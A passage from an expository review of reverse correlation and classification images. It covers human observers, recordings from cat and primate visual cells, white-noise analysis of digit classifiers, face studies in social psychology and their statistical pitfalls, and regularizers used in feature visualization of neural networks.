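The usual form of maximally informative dimensions makes the same Poisson assumption, so using it calls for care in psychophysics, where people answer yes or no and experimenters often aim for roughly equal numbers of each. Logistic regression uses both answers, and there is also a version of maximally informative dimensions for two-valued responses.

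### People and natural statistics

Researchers developed most of these corrections for single neurons. Neri (2025), in *Reverse correlation of natural statistics for ecologically relevant characterization of human perceptual templates*, was the first to test five of them on human observers. The experiments used conditions chosen so that human vision would behave like a template to varying degrees. Logistic regression and maximally informative dimensions did best. Both find the template that best accounts for the observers' answers, so neither relies on the symmetry that natural stimuli lack.

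Neri also identifies plausible situations in which these two methods mislead, and warns that ignoring them could lead to gross misinterpretation. An example for logistic regression follows from the theory. If a person answers "yes" to any strong contrast, dark or light, and the stimuli contain more extremely bright patches than equally extreme dark ones, logistic regression would return a template for bright patches. With photographic negatives of the same stimuli, it would return a template for dark patches, although the person had not changed.

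Maximally informative dimensions can work for this observer because the method allows a curve of any shape, including a U. An observer who uses several templates is harder to analyze. The method can search for several templates at once, but it then needs a curve with several inputs. Meyer, Williamson and colleagues calculate that with four templates and 25 intervals along each, describing one distribution takes 390,625 numbers.

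An experimenter can test whether one template is enough by keeping the task the same and changing the noise. Neri did this in an earlier study, *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching* (2015). People looked for a vertical Gabor patch in four kinds of noise: independent pixels, bars of random brightness, mixtures of Gabor patches at every orientation, and noise that varied in spatial frequency. If people used a fixed template, it would have to account for their answers in all four. Neri concluded that template matching is not enough to explain the elementary operations of human vision.

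### The same cells under noise and natural scenes

When neuroscientists switch from white noise to natural scenes, a cell's estimated template often changes. At least one of the estimates may be biased, or the cell may adapt and process the two kinds of stimulus differently. A nonlinear cell that does not adapt could also yield two different but accurate estimates, just as the unit that outputs the larger of two pixels does.

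In *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells in primary visual cortex*, Almasi, Meffin and colleagues (2020) recorded from the same cat cells while showing white Gaussian noise and natural scenes with equal overall contrast. They fitted a model with several filters per cell and a separate curve applied to each filter's output. They found about twice as many filters with natural scenes as with white noise.

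Patterns matching the filters reached much higher contrast in natural scenes, and controlling for this showed that it explained why natural scenes yielded more filters. The cells also mostly fired more to natural scenes, which might have given the fit more spikes to use, but the higher firing rates did not account for the extra filters.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an experiment with white noise could miss one of a cell's filters, even if the cell itself never changes. In white noise with 256 pixels, any given pattern accounts on average for 1/256 of the stimulus's energy. Suppose natural scenes put a tenth of their energy into the pattern that one filter responds to, so that the pattern is typically five times as strong as in white noise. Suppose also that the filter affects the cell only when the pattern is at least four times its typical strength in white noise. If the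 pattern's strength follows a bell curve in both cases, the filter will affect the cell for about one white-noise stimulus in 30,000 and about one natural scene in five, so an experimenter using white noise would have almost no chance of finding it.

This fits the results of Almasi and colleagues without assuming any adaptation, at least for the number of filters. The filters' shapes also changed, with natural scenes favouring filters tuned to finer detail, whereas an earlier study of the same part of the cat's brain found a shift towards coarser detail, so the choice of scenes or model probably contributes to the shift.

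Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, argue for adaptation in the retina. They fitted LN models to 172 marmoset cells, separately for white noise and for natural movies. They then froze the spatial filter fitted to one kind of stimulus and refitted the rest of the model to the other. If the filter were a fixed property of the cell, and both fits had found it, using it with the other stimulus would not make the model's fit worse.

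The correlation between predicted and recorded responses was lower than for a model fitted to the right stimulus throughout, by 0.08 to 0.20 for white noise and by 0.02 to 0.08 for movies, depending on the cell type. In all four cell types, the movie filters had a stronger surround, a ring around the centre with weights of the opposite sign. In one type, the centre was also larger.

Vystrčilová and colleagues consider whether movies simply determine the filter less precisely because they contain little fine detail. They reply that cells of this kind are known to have surrounds, which the white-noise filters lack, so those filters can't just be the more accurate ones. This is a good argument against treating white noise as the neutral choice, but weaker evidence for adaptation. A surround covers many squares of noise, whose random values largely cancel, whereas a movie often brightens or darkens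 the whole area at once. If the surround affects the cell only above some threshold, it will appear in the movie filters but not the noise filters, even though the cell hasn't changed.

They also tested whether efficient coding could explain the adaptation. Under this hypothesis, the retina should remove predictable structure from natural scenes, and a stronger surround could help by flattening the spectrum. In one cell type, the movie filters flattened it by 10 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the white-noise filters and 88 per cent for filters designed to flatten it. The movie filters of the other three types barely flattened it, so efficient coding explains little of the change.

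A shared probe stimulus would help separate the explanations, as Vystrčilová and colleagues note, but their recordings didn't include one. An experimenter could flash the same picture just after white noise and just after a movie. If a cell has adapted, its responses to the picture should differ between the two conditions. If the responses match, the difference between the two templates comes from the estimates or from a fixed nonlinearity.

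### When the observer is unsure where to look

Human observers also respond nonlinearly when they don't know exactly where a target will appear. They may apply the same template at several positions and answer "yes" if any position gives a strong enough match. The average gradient is then a mixture of shifted copies of the template.

Take the template from the five-pixel example that compared a middle pixel with its neighbours, (0, −1, 2, −1, 0). Suppose the observer applies it at the correct position and one pixel to either side, and each position decides the answer equally often. The classification image is

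[(−1, 2, −1, 0, 0) + (0, −1, 2, −1, 0) + (0, 0, −1, 2, −1)] / 3 = (−0.33, 0.33, 0, 0.33, −0.33)

This is the same picture that came from smoothing the template over three pixels, although here the experimenter has smoothed nothing and the noise can be perfectly white. More trials would only reproduce the blurred picture more precisely.

Bosco Tjan and Anirvan Nandy found a way around the problem. Abbey and Eckstein describe the method as analysing the noise that masks the target when the observer answers incorrectly. Tjan and Nandy call the target in this role a "clamped signal". To see why the method works, suppose an observer monitors 100 separate positions and says "yes" if the match at any of them exceeds 3, in units where noise alone gives each match a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The target raises the match at its own position by 3.

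If the observer says "yes" when there is no target, noise at one of the 100 positions was responsible, but the experimenter doesn't know which. The average noise field therefore contains a faint copy of the template at every position, with a strength of about 0.03. If the observer misses a target, the noise at the target's position must have worked against the template. The average over misses contains a negative copy of the template with a strength of 0.80 at that position, and copies with a strength of only 0.004 everywhere else. Reversing the sign gives a sharp template. The observer was equally uncertain on both kinds of trial, but on misses the experimenter knew the position of the relevant noise.

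Convolutional networks have a similar structure, because later layers often keep only a channel's strongest response across positions. Averaging white noise for a unit that outputs this maximum would blur its template in the same way. Activation maximization would produce a sharp picture, because the search settles on one position and draws the template there, but the picture would not show that the unit responds equally well to the pattern elsewhere.

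### A million noise images and a digit classifier

A trained network with fixed weights doesn't adapt between stimuli, which removes one explanation that complicates work on neurons. It can also be tested with many stimuli without fatigue. In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Ali Borji and Sikun Lin passed a million white-noise images, each 28 by 28 pixels, through a small convolutional network that recognized handwritten digits with 99.2 per cent accuracy. For each digit, they averaged the noise images that the network classified as that digit.

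A person can easily recognize the averages for 0 to 7. The network labelled most of the noise as 8, perhaps because an 8 shares much of its structure with other digits. When given the averages as input, the network classified all of them correctly except the 8, which it labelled 2.

Borji and Lin then used the averages as templates to measure how much information they carried. They assigned each test digit to the template with which it had the largest dot product, and did the same with three other sets of templates. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

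| Templates | Accuracy on test digits |
|---|---|
| Noise averages from the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| Noise averages from a logistic regression classifier | 47.6% |
| Average training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| The logistic regression classifier's own weights | 83.8% |

The noise averages from logistic regression did not look like digits, yet they classified almost twice as well as the legible ones from the convolutional network. The convolutional network's averages were the worst templates in the comparison, which gives little support to Borji and Lin's suggestion that the legible averages may mean convolutional networks extract features much as human vision does.

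The scoring method probably explains part of the gap between the logistic regression classifier's noise averages and its weights. A digit that the classifier rarely sees in noise tends to have a stronger average, because only unusual noise images are classified as that digit, and a stronger template gives the highest dot product more often. The convolutional network has a further problem, since its average gradient over noise may not resemble its gradient near a real digit. Borji and Lin partly tested this on networks that distinguished two digits, by adding faint digits to the noise over about 10 million trials. The template from pure noise was fainter but similar in form, so the change of stimuli did limited harm for this simple task.

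On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the averages no longer resembled the classes. Used as templates, they scored 23.7 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent for the average training images. Borji and Lin suggest one possible reason, which is that the objects in these photographs vary in position and pose, while the digits are centred and upright. This variation would produce the same kind of blur as position uncertainty in a human observer.

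To get clearer results from fewer trials, they replaced white noise with random mixtures of Gabor patterns, using statistics from the training images to choose the mixtures. The averages looked more like their classes, but they were not always better templates. Accuracy rose from 25.8 to 35.5 per cent on handwritten digits but fell slightly, to 21.7 per cent, on CIFAR-10.

The method weakened further on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Borji and Lin used a million structured noise images, at a much lower resolution than the networks had trained on. With the best of seven networks, the averages classified 0.18 per cent of photographs correctly, against 0.1 per cent for guessing. That network assigned no noise images to 564 of the classes. Four of the other networks each assigned none to at least 994 classes, so almost no class had images to average.

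In their most extreme case, Borji and Lin used stimuli from briefly trained autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and reconstruct images. These stimuli already contained faint digits, and about 100 of them were enough to produce classification images. But if the stimuli look like digits, averaging the ones that any reasonably accurate classifier labels 3 will give something like a 3. The substitution test here would be to run the same stimuli through the logistic regression classifier, whose white-noise averages didn't look like digits. If digits now appear in the averages, they come from the autoencoder.

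## Letters and faces recovered from random noise

Unlike Borji and Lin's autoencoder stimuli, white noise has no built-in shapes that could reappear in an average. In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) used it to study illusory perceptions, like the faces people see in clouds. They asked observers to find the letter S in one experiment and a smile on a face in another. The noise contained neither, but the observers firmly believed they saw them, and reverse correlation recovered both from their answers.

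### A letter that none of the images contained

*A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation* (Roop, Parrell and Lammert, 2023) describes an experiment in which each observer judged 20,000 images made of randomly black or white pixels. In experiments of this kind, the experimenter tells the observer that half the images contain a target hidden in the noise (Schyns, Zhan and colleagues, *Revealing the information contents of memory within the stimulus information representation framework*, 2020). The experimenter then subtracts the average of the images that got a "no" from the average of those that got a "yes".

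No single image looked much like an S. Roop and colleagues simulated the experiment with images of 50 by 50 pixels. At that size, the correlation between a random image and any fixed template is typically about 0.02, positive or negative, and the best match among 20,000 images would reach only about 0.08. Schyns and colleagues attribute the "yes" answers to such small correlations.

A stable S in the average must come from the observer's answers or from something the analyst does to the averages afterwards, not from the noise. If the answers had nothing to do with the images, the two averages would differ only by random speckle, which fades as trials accumulate. The answers depend on the observer and on the instructions, which named the letter.

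Telling an observer which letter to look for does not specify the letter's shape, however. For one observer, NL, the result resembled a lowercase Verdana "s" stretched horizontally. If nothing in the session suggested that shape, the shape is evidence about NL. An experimenter could check this by asking NL to find a different letter in the same images. Anything that appeared in both results would come from the images, the analysis, or a general habit such as attending to the centre.

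Gosselin and Schyns interpret the recovered S as a representation in memory. Another of their papers, *You are about to see pictorial representations!* (2003), places such perceptions on a continuum between imagery and perception. But an observer could also produce an S by following a deliberate rule, such as answering "yes" whenever the upper left looks dark and curved. The classification image would look the same whether the observer saw an S or followed a rule that produces one. In *Faces in the mist*, Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) point out that people who know the exact target may adopt a search strategy specific to it.

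The smile experiment gave observers more help. *Stimulus Requirements for Face Perception* reports that they looked at faces without mouths, with noise added. The rest of the face indicates where a mouth belongs and roughly how wide it should be, so the position and size of the recovered mouth may come from the stimulus. Its upward curve is better evidence of what the observer was looking for. Asking observers to look for a frown in the same images would test this, since the curve should then reverse.

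### What the analyst does to the average

Gosselin and Schyns smoothed their averages. Roop and colleagues note that this assumes the observer was not looking for fine detail. Smoothing also makes chance resemblances stronger. If an analyst compares an average of pure speckle with 300 unrelated shapes, the best correlation will be about 0.06 when the average has 2,500 independent pixels, and about 0.29 when smoothing leaves only 100 independent values. The analyst can find the right baseline by shuffling the observer's answers among the trials, then averaging, smoothing and matching in the same way.

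Roop and colleagues reanalysed answers from an earlier experiment in which five people each looked for faces in about 10,500 images of pure noise. Their method, compressive sensing, assumes a sparse template, as Mineault's does, but builds it from cosine waves and keeps only the strongest 16 to 64. The resulting pictures looked smoother and more like faces than the plain averages did, and they predicted held-out answers better for all five people. For one person, accuracy rose from 56 to 61 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

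The better predictions show that the method does more than improve the pictures' appearance, although Roop and colleagues chose the number of waves using the same answers they later predicted, which would slightly inflate the result. They also say that the data, not the method, made the faces smooth and symmetrical. This is plausible for smoothness. White noise gives each wave, fine or coarse, the same chance of being among the strongest, and there are many more fine waves, so shuffled answers would produce a fine texture. Symmetry is harder to judge by eye when a picture contains as few as 16 waves, because mirroring a cosine wave either leaves it unchanged or reverses its sign.

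### Faces in blobs, with and without an oval

Rieth and colleagues asked people to detect any face rather than a specific target. They also replaced white noise with randomly placed dark blobs of three sizes, which people can more easily interpret as objects. They had 699 students each judge the same 480 images in a single session, instead of testing a few observers over many sessions.

In the first 40 training trials, half the images contained an obvious face at the centre. The next 40 trials used fainter faces, and the last 40 contained only noise, as did the main experiment that followed. The experimenters encouraged students to answer "face" about half the time. A second group did the same task with letters, and a third looked for faces in images that all contained an oval about the size of the training faces.

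| Task | Students kept in the analysis | "Yes" answers in the main experiment | Classification image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 173 of 229 | 39% | Scattered dark patches, more on the left |
| Letters | 188 of 211 | 38% | Dark patches near the centre |
| Faces, with an oval | 201 of 259 | 41% | Dark patches roughly where eyes, nose and mouth would be |

The instructions strongly affected how often students answered "yes". In the second block of training without the oval, when half the images contained a face, students reported one in only 6 per cent of the noise-only images. This rose to 39 per cent in the main experiment. For a linear observer, such a rise amounts to a lower criterion, which produces more "yes" answers without changing the pattern of the template. The rate is therefore a poor measure of how often students had the impression of a face.

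Rieth and colleagues also excluded students who missed most of the easy faces or reported fewer than five faces or letters in the main experiment. Excluding them makes sense because people who never say "yes" provide nothing to average, but the results describe only students who accepted that there was something to find.

To test whether the patches could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the pairing of images and answers 5,000 times and compared each pixel's correlation with those from the shuffled pairings. In all three experiments, some dark patches had correlations well beyond what shuffling produced. This shows that darkness in those places influenced the answers, but it doesn't test whether the patches form a face. To test that, researchers could ask people who don't know the task what they see in the pictures made from the real and shuffled pairings.

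The blobs also limit the result. With 480 images of 230,400 pixels each, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so nobody can fully correct for the correlations between pixels. Apart from a rescaling of each pixel, the classification image is a weighted sum of the 480 blob pictures, no matter who gives the answers. The noise affected the choice of letters too. In a pilot, letters made only of straight strokes were too easy to detect, probably because the blobs contain no straight segments, so Rieth and colleagues chose nine letters with curves.

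The type of noise also affects how many faces people report. In an experiment in *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), 14 people counted faces in 90 noise images filtered to nine levels of fineness, and their counts were highest at some of these levels.

Everyone saw the same 480 images, so a chance pattern in them could have biased the result. To test this, Rieth and colleagues rotated the images by 180 degrees for about half the students. In the letter experiment, the patches leaned right with the original images and left with the rotated ones, so the lean came from the images. In the face experiments, the patches leaned left with both sets, which suggests that the lean came from the students. But this left bias was small, and in the first face experiment it was barely significant (p = 0.042).

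### What the oval did

The oval was the same in every image, so it could not correlate with the answers. It must have produced the face-like pattern by changing what the students did.

The oval may have led students to see faces in the same place. If students without it saw faces all over the image, the sum would blur into random patches, as it does when observers are unsure of a target's position. Rieth and colleagues favour this explanation, but say that each student might instead have looked consistently in one place that differed from student to student. Their data can't distinguish the two.

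Alternatively, the oval itself may have led the students to see a face. A dark blob that looks like an eye in the upper left of an oval might not look like anything on a plain background. With an outline on the screen, a student could also check for dark spots where the features should be, which is a simpler and less vague task than finding a face. The eyes, nose and mouth would still come from the students' knowledge of faces, but they might not have used that knowledge without the outline.

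The letter experiment partly supports the first explanation. Letters and faces both appeared at the centre during training, and the letter detections stayed there, so the students could keep to the centre. Faces may be easier to see away from it. This helps explain why the first picture was scattered, but it does not show that the scattered detections had the form of faces.

A square frame of the same size and in the same place as the oval would separate the explanations better, because it would show students where to look without suggesting a head. If the eyes, nose and mouth still appeared, alignment would be enough to explain them. If they appeared only with the oval, the oval must have done more than show students where to look.

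Another test would have students click on the centre of each face they see in images without an oval. The experimenter could then shift the images so that the clicks line up, and average them. People may tend to click on dark blobs, so the average could have a dark centre whatever they were looking for. A second group could look for animals in the same images to show how much of the pattern comes from clicking and shifting.

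### A face in every stimulus

In social psychology, most reverse correlation experiments go further and put a complete face into every image. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2024), in *Introducing the brief reverse correlation*, describe the usual design. The researcher chooses a base face, usually a blend of several photographs, and generates a new noise pattern for each trial. The participant sees two images, one with the noise added to the base face and one with it subtracted, and picks the one that better fits a category. The researcher averages the chosen noise patterns and adds the result to the base face:

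picture = base face + a × (average chosen noise)

In a second phase, separate judges rate the pictures without knowing how they were made. In an experiment by Ron Dotsch and colleagues, Dutch participants chose the face that looked more Moroccan. Judges rated the resulting faces as more criminal and less trustworthy when they came from more prejudiced participants.

Even a participant who chose at random would produce a picture of a face, because the base face is always present. By the substitution test, the picture's pose, lighting and most of its features come from the base face, and the participant can account only for how the picture differs from that face.

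Even those differences can be misleading, because of the factor a. In *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019) used the standard procedure, scaling each participant's average noise to match the range of pixel values in the base face. After 1,000 random choices, the average noise is only about 3 per cent as strong as a single noise pattern. Scaling restores its contrast, so random answers can change the face as visibly as consistent ones.

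The base face also affects which changes a participant prefers. A lighter patch beside the mouth might make one face look friendlier but not a bearded one. As with other nonlinear systems, the average noise reflects the gradient of the participant's response near the stimuli used, which here all resemble a single face. Adding this noise to the base face is like taking one large step of activation maximization from a fixed starting image. The resulting picture therefore shows how to make this particular face look more Moroccan to the participant, and it may differ from the face the participant would imagine.

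Researchers disagree about how much the choice of base face matters. *Positive Feeling, Negative Meaning*, a study of how people imagine the smiles of their own and other groups, maintains that it does not constrain the result. *Intergroup evaluative bias in facial representations of immigrants and citizens* used an average of White men's faces and notes that others have used the same base to study non-White groups. It also explains that researchers had to adjust the image's low-level properties to match the noise, because the noise would not otherwise distort the face meaningfully. So a base face can limit the result if its contrast or texture is unsuitable.

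A direct test would be to show the same participants the same noise patterns on two different base faces, then compare the average noise from each before adding it to either face. Judges should also rate each base face alone, to show what ratings it gets without any contribution from the participants. *Improving reverse correlation analysis of faces*, which examines data from 12 studies with five base faces, says that tests of the method's reliability and validity remain rare.

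In one such test, reported in *Reverse correlation images and real faces* (Ueda, 2025), participants memorized a particular face, so the resulting picture could be compared with a correct answer. They then repeatedly chose the noisy face that looked more like the one they had memorized. According to a face-recognition network, the picture from one group resembled the face that group had memorized more than the picture from a group that had memorized a different face did. The pictures therefore carried some information about the memorized faces, but the network could not always identify which face a group had memorized. Results also varied considerably between individuals and between faces.

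### Comparing a picture with random answers

Brinkman and colleagues developed a score called infoVal to detect participants whose choices were no more consistent than chance. It uses the average chosen noise, without the base face and before any scaling. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the pixel values of this average, its vector length is

x = √(p₁² + p₂² + …)

Random choices mostly cancel out in the average and leave a short vector. If the participant consistently prefers some feature, the chosen patterns reinforce one another and the vector is longer.

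Even a random participant's vector has some length, and the amount depends on the noise and the number of trials. To find out what to expect, a computer simulates 10,000 participants who pick one image at random from each pair, using the same stimuli as the real experiment. It calculates the vector length for each and takes the median. It then finds the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between the simulated lengths and their own median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives an estimate of the standard deviation, exact if the lengths follow a normal distribution. The score is

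infoVal = (x − median of simulated lengths) / (1.4826 × MAD)

A score above 1.96 counts as evidence that the participant did not answer at random. The simulated participants provide a null baseline because the same procedure is run on their answers, which contain no consistent pattern.

Brinkman and colleagues tested the score on more simulated participants, who chose the brighter of two images on some trials and guessed on the rest. When they guessed on every trial, 4.8 per cent scored above 1.96, which seemed to match the conventional error rate of 5 per cent.

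The match turned out to be a coincidence. Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, found that the computer code differed from the published formula in two ways. It measured length by adding up the absolute pixel values, which made almost no difference, and it left out the 1.4826, which made every score about 48 per cent too large. They repeated the simulation with the code as it was and with the published formula:

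| Trials answered at random | Above 1.96, original code | Above 1.96, published formula |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 62.5% | 97.0% | 87.8% |
| 75% | 55.3% | 30.2% |
| 87.5% | 12.5% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 4.1% | 0.6% |

If the simulated lengths followed a normal distribution, the original code would have flagged about 9 per cent of random participants, and the published formula would flag 2.5 per cent. The actual rates were both lower because the distribution is slightly skewed and has few values at the upper end, which happened to bring the faulty code's rate close to 5 per cent. The corrected score rarely flags random answers as consistent, but it misses more participants who answered consistently on only a minority of trials. The maintainer of the software that researchers use for these experiments accepted a correction from Schmitz and colleagues.

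The error also affects what Brinkman and colleagues reported about real people. They had 62 students in a laboratory and 89 people online choose the more male or more female face on 1,000 trials, starting from a gender-neutral base. With the original code, 68 per cent of the laboratory group and 54 per cent of the online group scored above the threshold of 1.96, and the average scores were 3.9 and 2.9. Dividing by 1.4826 lowers the averages to about 2.6 and 2.0, which puts the online average roughly at the threshold.

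Higher scores did go with pictures that were better by other measures. When participants repeated the task a few days later, those with higher scores produced pictures more similar to their first ones, and raters found their male and female faces more typical. Changing the overall size of the scores doesn't affect these relationships.

But infoVal measures consistency, whatever its source. The highest-scoring simulated participants ignored faces and chose the brighter image. A person who was asked to look for a trustworthy face but used the same rule would also score highly. The score depends only on the vector's length, not on its direction, which determines what the picture shows.

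Adding trials can lower the score. When the consistent part of the average is weak, infoVal is roughly proportional to g²/T, where g is the number of consistent answers and T is the number of trials. If a participant pays attention for 150 trials and then guesses, extending the experiment from 300 to 500 trials would lower the expected score by 40 per cent. Brinkman and colleagues likewise conclude from their simulations that a longer task can be less sensitive if people lose motivation.

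### Averages that hide the differences between people

Individual pictures are noisy, so many researchers average the pictures from everyone in a group and ask judges to rate only the group averages. *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure* (Cone and colleagues, 2020) showed that this can greatly increase false positives. According to Schmitz and colleagues, Cone and colleagues estimated that about 66 per cent of past research might have inflated false positive rates. This is an estimate of how many studies used vulnerable methods, not of how many findings are false.

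People in the same group produce different pictures, so two groups drawn from the same population will have slightly different averages. If enough judges compare the averages, they will reliably notice the difference, and a statistical test on their ratings will count it as a difference between the groups. The test accounts for variation among judges but not among the people who produced the pictures, because each group is represented by a single average picture.

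A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. Assume that ratings of individual pictures have a standard deviation of one point, that a group's average picture receives the average of its members' ratings, and that judges' opinions of the difference between two pictures also have a standard deviation of one point. If there is no real difference between the groups, a test with a nominal error rate of 5 per cent gives:

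| People in each group | Judges | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 38% |
| 50 | 400 | 63% |
| 200 | 100 | 17% |

Recruiting more judges makes the problem worse because they measure the accidental difference more precisely. Recruiting more people for the first phase helps by shrinking that difference. But if those people answer mostly at random, scaling the group's average noise to match the base face cancels this benefit by restoring the contrast of whatever pattern remains.

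Cone and colleagues recommend having judges rate the individual pictures. The analysis can then treat both the judges and the people who produced the pictures as samples from larger populations. Other researchers average small subgroups, which gives clearer pictures than individuals do and still leaves several per group to compare. Either approach also allows for possible differences in how members of a group imagine the category, which a single average conceals.

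An individual picture usually requires 300 to 1,000 trials, enough for participants to lose motivation. Schmitz and colleagues therefore tried showing 12 or 20 noisy faces on each trial instead of two. A participant who could compare all 12 perfectly would choose a noise pattern that matched the template about twice as well, on average, as the better of two opposite patterns. That would reduce the number of trials needed to about a quarter. But for the same total number of faces, six pairs would reveal slightly more about this ideal participant's template than one set of 12, so any advantage would have to come from saving time or effort. In two experiments, judges rated the new method's pictures at least as good as the usual method's.

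## Hand-written regularizers in activation maximization

The first priors for feature visualization were short, hand-written rules about pixels, such as a penalty on extreme values or on sharp differences between neighbours. They were less specific than a base face, which puts a face into every picture whatever the participant chooses. These rules don't specify what a gorilla looks like, so a recognizable gorilla in the result must come at least partly from the network. But the rules can determine how smooth the gorilla's fur looks, what surrounds it, and even how many gorillas there are.

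Researchers have mostly tried these rules on the output that an image classifier computes for a class such as "gorilla" or "tree frog". They usually maximize this output before the network converts its outputs into probabilities. As Olah and colleagues explain in *Feature Visualization*, the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

### Shrinking, blurring and clipping

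Erhan and colleagues used very little regularization in 2009. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) reports that Simonyan and colleagues obtained slightly discernible images for a network's final layers in 2013 by penalizing squared pixel values. Yosinski and colleagues get the same effect by multiplying every pixel by a number below 1 after each step. Zero is each pixel's average value in the training images, so this pulls the picture towards the average training image. It removes extreme pixel values but does not distinguish fur from static of the same overall contrast. For a linear unit, the resulting image still has the same pattern as the unit's weights.

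Blurring weakens fine detail more than coarse detail. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel keeps 95 per cent of the contrast of stripes that repeat every 20 pixels, but only 29 per cent for stripes that repeat every 4. When the search blurs the image every few steps, the losses compound. If a linear unit's gradient is equally strong for both patterns, the coarse stripes end up nearly 50 times as strong as the fine ones. Edges consist partly of fine detail, so blurring softens the outlines in the picture whether or not the unit responds best to soft ones.

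After shrinking and blurring, almost every pixel still carries some pattern, because changing almost any pixel affects the activation a little. Yosinski and colleagues therefore tried setting pixels to zero if their values were small, or if they seemed to contribute little to the activation. One setting blanked 90 per cent of the pixels at a time. The result is an object, or pieces of one, on a flat background. Rules like this may not correspond to any penalty R(x), so we can't always interpret them as a probability distribution over images.

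To combine the regularizers, Yosinski and colleagues looked at the results of 300 random settings and chose four that complemented each other. The gorilla unit gave fine patterns with strong shrinking and no blur, coarse patterns with the widest blur, and a few separate regions with half the pixels blanked. The unit was the same each time, so the fineness and the blank areas came from the prior. Whatever makes all the versions recognizable as gorillas more likely comes from the unit.

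### Penalizing differences between neighbours

Mahendran and Vedaldi penalize total variation in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015). The penalty takes the size of the brightness change between each pixel and its neighbours, raises it to a power β, and sums the results over all pixels.

The power β affects which images the penalty favours. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 1 along a row. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 whether the rise happens in one jump or in ten equal steps. With β = 2, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.1 in total for the ten steps, so the search replaces sharp edges with gradual ones. A power of 1 preserves edges and favours flat patches between them, but it also penalizes isolated spikes less strongly. Making a spike ten times as high multiplies its penalty by 10, compared with 100 when β = 2. Mahendran and Vedaldi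 saw spikes at β = 1 when they reconstructed a photograph from the activations of a middle layer.

They openly use the prior to restore some of an image's low-level information. A classifier discards much of this because it doesn't need it to name the object, but the information is still useful in a picture. The restored information comes from the prior by design.

### Moving the image during the search

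Another regularizer shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that the search maximizes the average activation over many slightly different versions. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that random shifts alone produced larger and crisper structures in the image for the "tree frog" unit of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5 per cent, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and then shift it again by up to 8 pixels.

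For a linear unit, averaging over shifts blurs the template by replacing it with a mixture of shifted copies. Observers who were unsure where to look produced the same blur. A "tree frog" output tolerates small shifts, so averaging affects it much less. The transformations mainly remove patterns that depend on exact alignment with the pixel grid, including checkerboards from layers that skip positions. But if a unit does depend on exact alignment, the picture will not show it.

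### The same objective in different coordinates

Olah and colleagues also changed how the search represents the image. It adjusts the strength and position of waves at each spatial frequency (a Fourier parameterization) instead of adjusting pixels. This adds no penalty and excludes no image, but it gives very different pictures.

To see why, let z be the numbers that the search adjusts and let a fixed matrix A turn them into the image, so x = Az. The gradient with respect to z is Aᵀ∇s. A step of size η along it changes the image by

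ηAAᵀ∇s

A gradient step over pixels changes the picture by η∇s. If the search is instead over coordinates z, where the picture is Az, a step changes the picture by ηAAᵀ∇s. For a linear unit the gradient is always w, so n steps from a blank image give the picture nηAAᵀw. A quadratic penalty gives the same picture, tCw, when C is AAᵀ and t, which grows as the penalty weakens, equals nη. Olah and colleagues scale the frequencies so that all the entries of z have equal energy in natural images, and they remove the colour correlations they measured in the training set. That makes AAᵀ approximately the covariance of natural images.

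If the objective had a single peak, the parameterization would not affect the final picture given enough steps, but it could if the search stopped early. Suppose the objective is a + b − (a² + b²)/2, where a is the strength of a coarse pattern and b the strength of a fine one. The peak is at a = b = 1. With steps of size 0.1, a search over a and b directly gets more than 99 per cent of the way to the peak in 50 steps. If the parameterization scales the fine pattern down by a factor of 10, the picture after 50 steps has over 99 per cent of the coarse pattern but only 5 per cent of the fine one. The fine pattern takes about 5,000 steps to reach 99 per cent.

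Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps and couldn't tell whether their parameterization only speeds up the search or also regularizes it. They found that ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, and that the parameterization reduced fine patterns even with every other regularizer off. Both can be true, because stopping any search early has the same effect as assigning low probability to the directions in which it moves slowly.

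Their optimizer, Adam, strengthens this effect by rescaling each step so that entries with small and large gradients move at similar speeds. For a linear unit, every entry of z then grows at the same rate, so A alone determines how strong each frequency becomes. The unit determines only roughly where the light and dark parts of each wave fall.

When the objective has several peaks, the parameterization can also change which one the search reaches. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) gives an example with two numbers, each with equally good solutions at 1 and −1. If the numbers start at 0.5 and −0.1 and are optimized separately, they end at 1 and −1. If each number is instead the sum of its own part and a shared part, the first number's larger gradient pushes the second above zero, and both end at 1 and stay there even with more steps.

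Some parameterizations do exclude certain images. The same article describes a search over the weights of a small network that computes a colour for each position in the image. The results look vaguely like paintings made with beams of light, and making this network deeper gives finer detail. The style comes from the small network, regardless of which unit the search maximizes.

### Fixing the spectrum

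Fel and colleagues found that Olah's method breaks down on newer architectures. When they applied it to a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, the pictures had much more energy in fine detail than photographs do. Their alternative, MACO, fixes the strength of every frequency to its average over a set of natural images, r, and lets the search adjust only the phases φ, which determine where each wave's peaks fall:

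x = F⁻¹(r × exp(iφ))

Here F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. Fel and colleagues chose phases because people rely on them more than on strengths to recognize objects. The method needs no λ, and the only transformations it needs during the search are random crops and added noise.

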